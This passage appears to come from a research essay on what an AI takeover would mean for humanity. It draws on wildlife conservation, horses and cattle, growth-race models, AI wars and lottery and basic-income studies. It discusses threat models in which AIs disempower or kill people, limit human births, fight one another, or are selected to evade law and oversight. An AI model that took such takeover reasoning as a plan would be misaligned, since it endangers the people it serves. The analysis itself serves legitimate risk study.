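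A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued in 2026 that AIs are unlikely to kill about half of humanity. The critic reasoned that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate fraction. Overall, the critic gave a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

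These figures can look more hopeful than they are because they cover worlds with and without a takeover, and in nearly all of the good outcomes AIs never take power. If AIs do take over, the critic expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

The point about resistance is good, because Greenblatt's cost estimates are mostly about delay, and people who fight back would cause other losses. The comparison with airliners is less convincing, because an AI with a slight motive to save people could decide how many shelters to build, whereas nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash. If the AI could disarm people without killing them, their resistance would give it much less reason to exterminate them.

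## Using wildlife conservation as a comparison

People have long decided the fate of weaker species, which gives some evidence about how strong agents treat weak ones when sparing them takes little effort. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses this evidence to argue that AIs will probably let humanity survive on a small, permanent share of resources. In the comments, one reader objects that humans have a bad record with wildlife and indigenous peoples, so there is no reason to expect better from AIs trained on human writing. Another answers that people devote some effort to endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI economy would be enough to preserve humanity. The first reader agrees, but adds that people wouldn't get to choose what kind of existence they had. Examples are easy to find for either view, so it helps to start with totals.

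### How much people spare

Protected and conserved areas cover 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of its sea, according to the August 2026 figures in Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. Governments have promised to protect 30% of each by 2030, but they designate much more than they leave alone. According to CMScoms' *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026), 3.3% of the ocean is truly off limits. On land, Jones and colleagues (2018) found that a third of the protected area was under intense pressure from roads, farms and towns. Klimmek et al. (2026) report that only 6.7% of protected and conserved areas have any recorded assessment of how effectively they are managed.

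*Financing Nature* (Deutz and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world spent $124 to $143 billion on conservation in 2019, or about 0.15% of its output. Halting the loss of biodiversity would take $722 to $967 billion a year by 2030, so spending was roughly a sixth of what was needed. Governments also spent $274 to $542 billion a year on subsidies that damage nature.

Some conservation funding gaps are small. In *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets*, McCarthy and colleagues (2012) calculated that $3.4 to $4.8 billion a year would lower the extinction risk of every species then known to be threatened. For birds, which they studied in most detail, only 12% of the money needed was available. More recently, a report described by HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments, found that international funding for the 30% target is $4 billion a year short.

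The table compares these costs with what an AI economy would give up to preserve Earth.

| Cost | Fraction of the payer's total resources |
|---|---|
| Halting the loss of biodiversity | About 1% |
| What people spent on conservation in 2019 | 0.15% |
| Lowering the extinction risk of all known threatened species | 0.005% |
| Leaving Earth its sunlight, for an economy that uses the Sun's whole output | 0.000000045% |
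| Delaying expansion by a year to preserve Earth | 0.000000018% |

An AI economy as generous as people are could pay for Earth's sunlight more than 3 million times over. This is the most optimistic reading of the comparison, and it is close to Christiano's inference from human kindness. But people left a bill of 0.005% mostly unpaid, although many would have liked someone to pay it. The beneficiaries were scattered across many countries, and paying was nobody's main job. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect is possible in AIs.

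### Counting threatened species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. In December 2026 it listed 50,633 of 180,090 species, or 28%, as threatened, according to *Tachan de la Lista Roja dos especies, pero otras peligran* (Varona, 2026). Most species have never been assessed, and those that have are not a random sample, so this figure doesn't show that people threaten 28% of all species, let alone that humanity would have a 28% chance of a similar fate. Birds are a better guide because assessors have covered all of them. IUCN counts 11.5% of bird species as threatened, although 61% have declining populations.

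Changes in the total number of threatened species are also easy to misread. Earlier in 2026, The Namibian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* reported 49,505 threatened species out of 175,909. The number of threatened species has since risen by more than 1,100, but assessors have added over 4,000 species to the list, so the share is still 28%.

A count of surviving species doesn't show how few animals may be left in each. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild sea mammals about 40 million, while humans weigh 390 million tonnes and livestock 630 million. Wild animals make up about 6% of the mass of all mammals, or 2% on land. A later study by the same group estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their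 domestic animals combined. Most mammal species have survived since then, even though the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by about 70%.

### Which places people spare

Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, compared protected land with other land in 147 countries. The protected land tended to be higher, steeper, farther from roads and cities, and less suitable for farming, so much of it would probably have stayed wild without protection. When they later compared protected land with similar unprotected land, protection still reduced clearing in 75% of countries. But accounting for location cut the estimated benefit by at least half in about 80% of countries.

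Venter and colleagues (2018) found that governments adding protected areas between 2004 and 2014 still avoided good farmland instead of seeking out land with threatened animals. The new areas brought 85 more threatened vertebrate species under protection. For the same cost, a different choice of land could have covered more than 2,500.

Remote habitats stop protecting species once people want something there. Discover Magazine reports that 125 of the 201 mollusc species found only at deep-sea vents are at risk of extinction, with mining as a threat. People can also harm species whose habitat they don't want. In April 2026, the Red List classified the emperor penguin as Endangered because the loss of sea ice will probably halve its population by the 2080s, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). The ice is melting as a by-product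 of industry elsewhere, and Christiano expects a fast-growing AI economy to do most of its damage to people in the same way.

The high seas are an exception to the pattern of protecting remote places. They make up over 60% of the ocean's surface, but IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) says that protected and conserved areas cover only 1.66% of them. The figure for national waters works out at more than 20%. A treaty with a general procedure for creating reserves on the high seas came into force only in January 2026. Before that, governments had created a few through regional agreements, for example around Antarctica, but no country could impose a reserve on the others, however little it would have cost. If several AI systems shared power, each might be willing to spare Earth but have no way to make the others do the same.

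Whether Earth would resemble a steep hillside or a fertile valley depends on when the choice is made and which resources are scarce. At first Earth is the most valuable land, because all the factories, mines and power stations are there. Earth's sunlight would be trivial to an economy that ran on the Sun's whole output, but its matter would be less so. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, but the giant planets are mostly gas, and Earth has half the mass of the four rocky ones. The collectors in Drescher's swarm need only half of Mercury. If the economy needed far more rock and metal than that, Earth would be the largest deposit within easy reach. The evidence on location is therefore discouraging about the early years of growth, and encouraging about later ones only if sunlight matters more than rock.

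### Horses and cattle

People have kept horses and cattle mainly because the animals are useful. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million to 4.5 million as motor vehicles replaced them, and it has only partly recovered. The country had one horse for every five people in 1912 and has one for every fifty today.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI that felt this way about humans wouldn't kill them, provided it liked them more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

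The numbers support Soares's reading, but they also show that people will spend quite a lot on animals out of affection. Keeping a horse costs thousands of dollars a year, and Americans keep millions that do no necessary work. But affection didn't keep the horse population at its old level. The number of horses depends on how many their owners want, and the owners' wealth has had little effect on it. The US economy is about seven times as large as it was in 1959, while the number of horses has grown by only half.

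The number of horses fell by about 3% a year between 1912 and 1959. Owners sent many to slaughter, but the decline was slow enough that they could have achieved it just by breeding fewer foals. An AI that wanted fewer humans could likewise limit births and wait, without breaking a promise not to kill anyone.

Cattle are still useful, and there are about 1.5 billion of them. Together they weigh roughly 20 times as much as all wild land mammals combined. But being useful has helped their numbers much more than their quality of life. Farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before the age of three, though cattle can live for about 20 years. It also didn't save their wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in Poland in 1627. And cattle may not stay useful. Soares expects their numbers to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

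Retired humans would be closer to horses than to cattle. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as good news, because farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing something, and a technologically mature AI would gain nothing from using people that way. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would farm humans for labor, but less advanced AIs might need human workers for a while, or want people for experiments. Affection can also do harm. Because buyers liked the look, breeders have given bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

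### Advantages that animals don't have

Conservationists have to guess what a whale wants, but an AI could ask people whether they minded losing the oceans, and understand the answer. This removes ignorance as a source of bad treatment, though it doesn't help against an agent that understands and has other priorities. When the US government made Yellowstone a national park in 1872, the Tukudika, a Shoshone people, were living there. They could explain that it was their home, but within about a decade the government had pushed them out.

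Humans will also have created the AIs, whereas no animal created humanity. People often feel they owe something to parents and founders, and AIs might feel something similar. But people who had built one AI could threaten it by building a rival, and humans have treated dangerous animals much worse than harmless ones. American governments paid bounties for dead wolves until almost none were left outside Alaska and northern Minnesota. Wolves began to recover only after they had stopped being a serious threat to anyone's livelihood. By analogy, humans might be safest once AIs were so far ahead that guarding against people took almost no effort, and in danger before then.

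The most important difference may be that AIs learn from human writing, in which people matter more than anything else, whereas wolves had no influence on human values. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this could leave AIs with about as much goodwill toward humans as humans would have toward a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. But human writing also records how people treat animals that get in their way, so an AI could learn either that intelligent beings matter or that the strong decide who matters. Developers try hard to teach the first lesson, which gives humans a better chance than animals had, but nobody has tested whether AIs would still act on it after a takeover.

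Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that there is only one humanity. Conservationists have to divide their money among 50,633 threatened species, while an AI would face a single decision that every AI would know about. Humanity could hardly disappear through the kind of oversight that befell five Australian marsupials now confirmed extinct. Few people ever knew that these species existed, and feral cats and foxes probably killed them off.

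### Disadvantages that animals share or escape

Conservation mostly protects species, not individuals. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) describes two recent successes. Sei whales have increased from about 15,000 adults in the 1970s to 45,000, though that may still be 50 to 70% below their number in 1956. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, has more than 1,200 adults in the wild and is no longer classed as threatened. A recovering Australian marsupial mentioned in The Namibian lives in 0.04% of its original range. If humans had the same fraction of Earth's land, they would live in an area slightly smaller than Latvia.

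By these standards, a catastrophe for people could count as a success. The Red List's criteria cover declines over the past three generations, small populations and small ranges. If 99.9% of humanity died and the number of survivors stayed stable at 8 million, humans would probably not count as threatened a century later.

The oryx was extinct in the wild before people reintroduced it from captive herds. An AI could do the same with humans. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author considers an AI that is too stingy even to upload people. It keeps only genetic data and the contents of the internet, then restarts humanity later, when it is more convenient. He accepts that this would kill everyone now alive, so few of those people would call it a rescue, though a conservationist might.

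People also manage the animals they protect. Rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 to keep the population at around 7,000, because they thought more would damage the park's ecosystem. This shows that even sincere protectors may put something else ahead of the individuals in their care. Soares suggests that humans who decided to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example to end wild animals' suffering or to suit their own taste. An AI that treated humanity this way might end up keeping a facsimile of it.

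People do some conservation out of need rather than generosity. "We all depend on the ocean for our survival," the director of the United Nations' conservation monitoring center told IUCN, noting that ocean life produces over half of the world's oxygen. Machines don't need oxygen, so they would lack this motive. The $124 to $143 billion that people spend on conservation includes work such as protecting the sources of drinking water. A better measure of generosity is the roughly $24 billion spent on protected areas, about 0.03% of world output, though part of that benefits tourists. But nobody's survival depends on the Arabian oryx, so at least some of the spending must come from concern for the animals or pleasure in their existence. Even a tenth of the protected-area budget would be a far larger share of world output than the share of its own output that an AI would need to spend on Earth.

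More worryingly, people generally began to protect nature after they had become rich and much of it had gone. Whalers killed hundreds of thousands of sei whales before governments protected them, and hunters wiped out the wild oryx before anyone released new herds. An AI economy might also become more generous as it grew, since preserving Earth would take a shrinking fraction of its resources. But humans would benefit only if they survived the period of fastest growth.

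### What the record can support

Wildlife conservation shows that strong agents sometimes use resources to spare weak ones, but don't always do so even when it would take very little. It can't supply a probability for humanity's survival, because humans made all of the thousands of decisions to protect or destroy a species, guided by emotions that evolved for life among relatives and neighbours. If AIs lack those emotions, more examples of human conservation wouldn't help predict how AIs would treat humans.

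The comparison is more informative about what protection is like for those who receive it. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted 3,749 occasions since 1892 on which governments in 73 countries weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas. These governments removed all protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain. Most of the changes made way for large-scale mining, farming, construction and similar uses. Other people could object, and sometimes they won in court or at an election. The animals depended on people to object for them, and humans without power of their own would similarly need some AI to object on their behalf.

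## Testing the share against competition

Suppose every AI economy but one is willing to support humanity. The exception spends nothing on people, reinvests what it saves and grows slightly faster. Given enough time, it will become larger than all the others combined, and it may then buy them out or conquer them. This is an example of competitive pressure, in which rivals that devote more of their output to growth or power tend to outgrow or defeat the rest. Competitive pressure could end support for humans even if hardly anyone wanted that. Whether it would depends mostly on how much supporting people slows growth and how long the competition lasts.

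### Two economies that differ only in generosity

Imagine two AI economies of equal size that reinvest everything they produce, except that one of them first pays a fraction e of its output to humans. Its growth rate is then lower by the same fraction. By the time the other economy has doubled n times, the generous one has this size relative to it:

2^(−n × e)

Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output and about 111 times to equal all the starlight in the reachable universe, given Ord's estimate of that starlight.

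| Fraction paid to humans | Shortfall after 44 doublings | Shortfall after 111 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.003% | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 7% |
| 1% | 26% | 54% |
| 10% | 95% | 99.95% |

An economy that pays out one millionth of its output can easily withstand this kind of competition. Its rival would have to double more than 6 million times to become a hundred times as large as the generous economy, and there is room for only about a hundred doublings. If the generous economy pays out 10%, however, it will be only a small fraction of its rival's size by the time the rival uses as much energy as the Sun emits.

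If people keep the 20 terawatts they use today, their share falls to a millionth of the economy's energy only after about 20 doublings. If the generous economy uses E terawatts when it starts to give people a fixed h terawatts, it ends up smaller than its rival by the fraction h / E. With h at 20, that is 1% if the economy starts at 2,000 terawatts, 10% if it starts at 200, and half if it starts at 40. Almost all of this loss comes in the first few doublings, so a generous economy that gets through them can keep giving people this energy with little further loss.

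### Why a pause is more dangerous than a payment

Supporting people may also require an economy to delay its growth, for example while it builds shelters. If both economies double every year, a one-month delay leaves it about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't wait. Giving people 0.2% of output throughout all 44 doublings would have the same effect. A one-year delay leaves it half as large as its rival, and a three-year delay an eighth as large.

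Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth intact would delay an AI by up to three years. That loss is negligible for an AI with no rivals, but it could be disastrous in a race. Suppose two equal economies are competing for the Sun's light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one pauses for a year, together they still end up using all the light, but the one that paused gets a third of it instead of half.

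Rules that restrict early growth, such as a limit on waste heat or a ban on building over farmland and forests, are therefore the most vulnerable to competition. If everyone else stops at 2,000 terawatts to protect the climate, an economy of the same size that ignores the limit will be twice as large as each of the others a year later. Yet these rules protect things that a pension can't replace. Competition could plausibly leave people in sealed habitats with plenty of energy but no living planet.

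### When a few days decide a war

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that going a couple of days faster hardly increases what AIs as a whole can obtain, but a single AI that gets a couple of days ahead might take a much larger share from the others. AIs at war might also seize whatever people have. He adds that weaker AIs still trying to take power might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

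How much a two-day lead matters depends on how decisive small advantages are. One simple way to model a war gives the generous side this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + x^m)

Here x is the rival's size relative to the generous side, and m measures how decisive size is. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its size. If m is 100, a side with even a small lead is almost certain to win. The table assumes that the sides started equal and that economies double every year.

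| What the generous side gave up | Chance of winning if m = 1 | If m = 10 | If m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth of output over 44 doublings | 50% | 50% | 49.9% |
| Two days | 49.9% | 49% | 41% |
| One month | 49% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 1% of output over 44 doublings | 42% | 5% | Almost zero |

Nobody knows what m would be in a war between AIs, but an AI could spare a very small share of its output for people even if m is high, whereas pausing for a month could be fatal to it. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AIs would slow down for people while they have dangerous rivals, but a weak reason to doubt that they would support people with a small share of their output.

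The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, suggests that having to protect frail biological humans could also be a unique vulnerability for an AI. An enemy could threaten the people instead of attacking the AI, and the threat would work better the more the AI cared about them.

Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition ends early, and what happens to people depends on that AI's goals.

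### Selection over many generations

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will change what AIs are like as well as how large they grow. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs will probably meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

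Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish AIs, meaning those that behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI told never to break the law will tend to lose to one told only to avoid getting caught breaking it, because the second has more options. Selection could also be very fast, since Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

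Evolution has produced cooperation too, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual mechanisms would help people:

- Animals that return favors do well if they meet repeatedly, but retired humans would have few favors to offer.
- Animals also help relatives that share their genes. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs.
- Cooperative groups can defeat selfish ones, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including people who contribute nothing. It might also treat outsiders viciously, as chimpanzees do.

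The two-economy model leaves out part of the disadvantage that worries Hendrycks. An AI that cares about people will probably also refuse to deceive them, take their land or poison their air, and these refusals could set it back much more than a payment of one millionth. An AI that paid people a small fixed sum and was otherwise ruthless would fare better under selection, but people might not be safe around it.

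A slight concern for people could also disappear by accident. If each generation has a chance u of losing it, and no later generation regains it, the chance that it survives n generations is

(1 − u)^n

For a concern to have a 99% chance of surviving a million generations, the chance of losing it in each generation, u, must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thinks error-correcting codes and encryption could make copying mistakes this rare. He is less confident about preventing changes from learning or combining parts of different minds, and warns that preventing all of them might require a society in which nothing ever changes. For a concern as small as a trillionth, such accidental changes look more dangerous than slower growth.

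Bostrom also describes how competition could eliminate conscious minds altogether. He imagines uploaded minds that save money by hiring specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their decisions. More efficient competitors gradually replace the uploads that prefer to think for themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

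Bostrom distinguishes two ways to lose such a competition. Beings can die out, or they can survive in undiminished numbers while their share of wealth and population keeps falling. The case for a cheap retirement predicts the second outcome. Bostrom doubts it would last, because the faster-growing competitors might eventually take what the others still have.

Bostrom argues that a single country couldn't solve the problem by taxing the most efficient minds to subsidize the rest. Rivals without the subsidy would outgrow it, and if the country foresaw this, it might cut the subsidy even earlier. He doesn't quantify the disadvantage. If the subsidy supports a large part of the population, it might take 10% of output or more, and his conclusion follows. But a country that paid a millionth of its output to retired humans would gain almost nothing by stopping.

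### Taxing companies that can leave

Competition could also weaken support for people where they can still vote. Moravec warned that communities that tax robot companies too heavily will drive them away and lose the revenue, until they learn "modesty of expectation". He expected poorer countries to attract industry with lower taxes, since companies would no longer need a trained workforce.

Countries already compete on tax. The average official tax rate on company profits fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, according to the OECD. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals moved 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. But rates are still far above zero, and revenue from these taxes has held up as a share of national output. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on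 a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. That agreement weakened in 2025, when the G7 countries decided to exempt American groups from important parts of it.

Moravec was apparently right that competition pushes taxes down, but so far it hasn't come close to abolishing them, perhaps partly because companies need workers, customers and reliable courts, which are hard to find on a small island with low taxes. Robot companies would not need workers, and might not need human customers either, so they could move much more easily.

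A very small tax would still give companies little reason to move. Suppose a company doubles in size every year and would lose a month's growth by moving. If moving let it escape a tax of 10% of its output, it would make up the lost month within 10 months. At 1% this would take about 8 years, and at 0.1%, 83 years. The danger is again greatest at the beginning, when supporting people still takes a large part of output. The pensions that Barnett and colleagues proposed would take 13% of an American economy ten times its present size, enough to make companies leave.

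Moravec thought space would be the hardest place to tax. High taxes on large factories on Earth, along with the need for huge research projects, would push companies into space. If the parent company on Earth failed, its division in space would answer to no one and could rewrite the laws humans had built into it. He expected this untaxed frontier to develop faster than Earth, and entities there to devour neighbors that didn't keep up.

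His remedy was to build "police clauses" into every company. These would require law-abiding companies to act together against outlaws, by refusing to serve them or by using force, and perhaps also to defend Earth against threats from space. This could work while the law-abiding companies were stronger, but if the outlaws grew faster, they would eventually become stronger than the companies policing them.

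### Competition between the stars

Hanson (1998) presents the harshest version of the argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagines colonists who settle a star system, build up resources there and launch probes, or "seeds", toward other systems. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Eventually, the front of the expansion consists entirely of colonists who do whatever keeps them moving fastest.

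At this front, the average colony founds only one new colony, however many seeds it launches. If some colonists could found more while keeping pace, they could trade some of the extra growth for speed and form a new front ahead of the old one. Colonists who spend anything on other goals therefore average less than one new colony and gradually die out at the front. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that leaves charcoal and ash.

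Selection at such a front is much stronger than in the two-economy model, because the losses compound with every jump. If seeds travel a million light-years at a time, they need about 16,500 jumps to get to the most distant galaxies that anything leaving now could reach. Colonists who launched a millionth fewer seeds than their rivals at each jump would end up about 1.6% less numerous. If they launched 0.1% fewer, their rivals would outnumber them about 15 million to one. Shorter jumps would make the selection even stronger.

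However, the colonists at the front don't have to support the people on Earth, because the solar system, far behind them, can do that. Carlsmith also describes strategy-stealing, in which colonists with other values keep up by copying everything their most ruthless rivals do, and spend resources on what they care about only after the race is over. This could work for someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people, but it doesn't work for people who are already alive, because they need food during the race.

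People on Earth would still be in danger if faster-growing civilizations came back for the Sun. Hanson's model is of little help here because it leaves out differences in how hard settled systems are to defend. In the comments on Carlsmith's talk, one reader puts the chance that defense is easier than attack in space at about 80%. Attackers have to cross enormous distances, so those who arrive first could protect themselves with a small part of their resources. The reader also notes that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare, and the 80% figure is hardly more than a guess. But if defense is easier, a slow-growing solar system could keep supporting people after others had taken nearly everything else.

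Hanson lists coordination between colonies among the questions his model neglects. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Making everyone pay

A payment puts an economy at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't make the same payment. If both economies in the model pay 1%, or even 10%, they grow more slowly but stay equal.

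Small payments are also easy to enforce, because a cheat gains so little by avoiding them. Suppose a cheat starts with a thousandth of the resources of the economy that pays. It would take about 1,000 doublings to catch up by avoiding a payment of 1%, and about 10 million by avoiding a payment of a millionth. Limits on growth are much harder to enforce. If everyone else stopped growing, a cheat that doubled every year would catch up in ten years. Inspectors would have to find small hidden factories quickly, anywhere in the solar system.

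AI systems may be better than states at making such agreements. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could scan one another's motives and bind themselves permanently to an alliance. States can't bind themselves this way, since each new government can break its predecessor's promises. If war threatened, rival alliances would have to compete for members, and prospective members that cared about people or about more than growth could demand guarantees before joining.

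Carlsmith is optimistic about agreements to prevent arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. He is more worried about what he calls "locusts", which value growing and consuming resources as ends in themselves. AIs that want resources for some further purpose can agree not to waste them in a race, but a locust doesn't regard the race as a waste, so the others would have to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this prevention, but he finds it frightening because whoever had that much control could also create a tyranny or stop all progress.

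AIs might also coordinate without including people. An agreement to stop racing would leave them with more than enough to support humanity, but they would do so only if at least one party with bargaining power asked for it. If AIs learn to make binding agreements only after thousands of generations of competition, there may be no such party left.

Companies and governments have only begun to discuss limits on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance. In late 2026, agreements to limit AI development itself were still proposals.

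These first steps are mildly encouraging because they show that competitors will at least consider restraining themselves together. But agreements to limit progress are the hardest kind to enforce, and they would not by themselves reserve a share of output for people.

### A power without rivals

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control this kind of evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. With no outside competitors to lose to, it could spend 10% of its output on people. It would still have to prevent groups within it from growing strong enough to overthrow it.

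A singleton would face no competitive pressure to abandon people, but if it didn't care about them, no other power could protect them. If each AI power has an even chance of caring slightly about people, the chance that a single ruler cares is 50%. With five independent powers, the chance that at least one cares is 97%. The real difference would be smaller, because developers train AIs in similar ways and the powers would probably share many values. A power that cared would also have to protect people from those that didn't, which would be much easier if defense were easier than attack.

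## Judging whether people live well without an economic role

Even if the human share is ample and nobody can take it away, Premise 5 could still be false, because work gives people more than money and some things people want don't consist of energy, land or matter. Whether people would live well on that share depends on what makes a life good and on how people fare when their income no longer depends on their work.

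### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three groups. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. Under desire theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. Under objective-list theories, several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

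| Account | What a material share can buy | What it can't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Comfort, health, entertainment, perhaps direct control of mood | Very little, if the technology is good enough |
| Satisfied desires | Goods, travel, free time | Being useful, being the best, changing the world |
| A list of goods | Teachers, laboratories, time to spend with friends | Friendship itself, and achievements that matter because someone needed them |

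Premise 5 is easiest to defend if hedonism is true. A rich enough economy could probably keep everyone in a good mood, if necessary by acting directly on the brain. Many people see this as a reason to reject hedonism. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its users any experience they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them.

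On desire theories, whether people live well without an economic role depends on what they want. Someone who wants a garden and long evenings with friends can have both, but a desire to cure a disease can't be fulfilled if AI systems have already cured them all. An AI could also satisfy people by changing their desires. That counts as a success on simple desire theories, so many philosophers consider only the desires that a well-informed person would have on reflection.

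Surveys can measure different parts of well-being, though they can't settle which theory is right. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, separates happiness and life satisfaction from a sense of meaning or purpose. Life satisfaction follows the same logarithmic pattern as day-to-day happiness, within and between countries, but purpose doesn't. In Gallup polls of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were.

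Stevenson concludes that income alone does little to give people a sense of purpose, which seems right. A summary of her views by the University of Michigan's Ford School goes further, citing the same pattern as evidence that work has little to do with happiness. But most adults in poor countries work too, so the comparison can't show how they would fare if nobody needed their work.

### Income without the need to work

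Lotteries provide unusually clean evidence because chance decides who gets the money. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't won large prizes, and the difference showed no sign of fading after a decade. But the effect was small. Winning $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, or 4% of the typical variation in people's answers. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

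This is good evidence against the popular belief that sudden wealth makes people miserable, but it is little evidence about life without work, because most winners kept their jobs. In separate research on Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize.

Two recent trials gave people a monthly income for three years, with conflicting results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German trial, which compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month with 1,580 who didn't. When the trial began, all of them were aged 21 to 40, had modest incomes and lived alone. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about two-thirds of the comparison group. They also raised mental health by 0.31 standard deviations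 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Most of the improvement remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

The effect on life satisfaction is more than ten times that of a $100,000 lottery prize, for about half the money. The difference may be partly because the lottery winners were surveyed many years after they won. With so few recipients, each German estimate could also be off by about 0.2 in either direction.

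*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income adults in the United States who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but mental health was no better after the first year. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments had less effect because they went to households of about three people, while each German recipient controlled the whole sum. This is plausible, but neither trial tested it.

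Recipients in a German basic-income trial kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, according to FRIBIS, a basic-income research institute in Freiburg. They knew the payments would end, so they had a strong reason to keep their jobs. They also spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends, slept better and felt more in control of their lives. The trial therefore suggests that a secure income can help people who still have an economic role, but it didn't test whether income can replace that role.

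Citizens of the Gulf's oil states come closer to living permanently on wealth that others produce. *High Life Ratings Set GCC States Apart in Arab World*, a Gallup report by Crabtree, gives a median of 44% of nationals in five Gulf states who rate their lives highly enough to count as "thriving", almost the same as the 43% for 35 high-income countries. *Quality of Life and Satisfaction with Public Services in Qatar* reports that Qatari citizens are more satisfied with life than foreign residents are.

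International rankings are less useful here. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks 22nd globally in World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) puts Saudi Arabia one place above the United States, and Gulf News' *Why the UAE is still the happiest country in Arab world* puts the United Arab Emirates just above both. But these rankings cover all residents, and almost nine in ten people in the Emirates are foreigners, most of whom came to work.

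Gulf citizens haven't given up jobs either. Their governments pay out much of the oil money as salaries. In 2010, more than 90% of working nationals in Kuwait and the Emirates had public-sector jobs, according to bpb, Germany's agency for civic education. Some of these jobs may involve little work. In 2016, Dubai's ruler found empty desks on a surprise visit to government offices and dismissed nine senior officials. But even a job with few duties provides a title, colleagues and a reason to leave the house. The Gulf therefore shows that people can be content with mostly unearned income, but not that they can do without a position in society.

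### Being unemployed and being retired

Pensioners tend to be more satisfied with their lives than unemployed people, although neither group has a job. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used German surveys from 1984 to 2009 in which people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Among 2,115 people who retired from a job, average satisfaction barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. Among 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47, although their daily lives hardly changed and their incomes rose by only about 6%.

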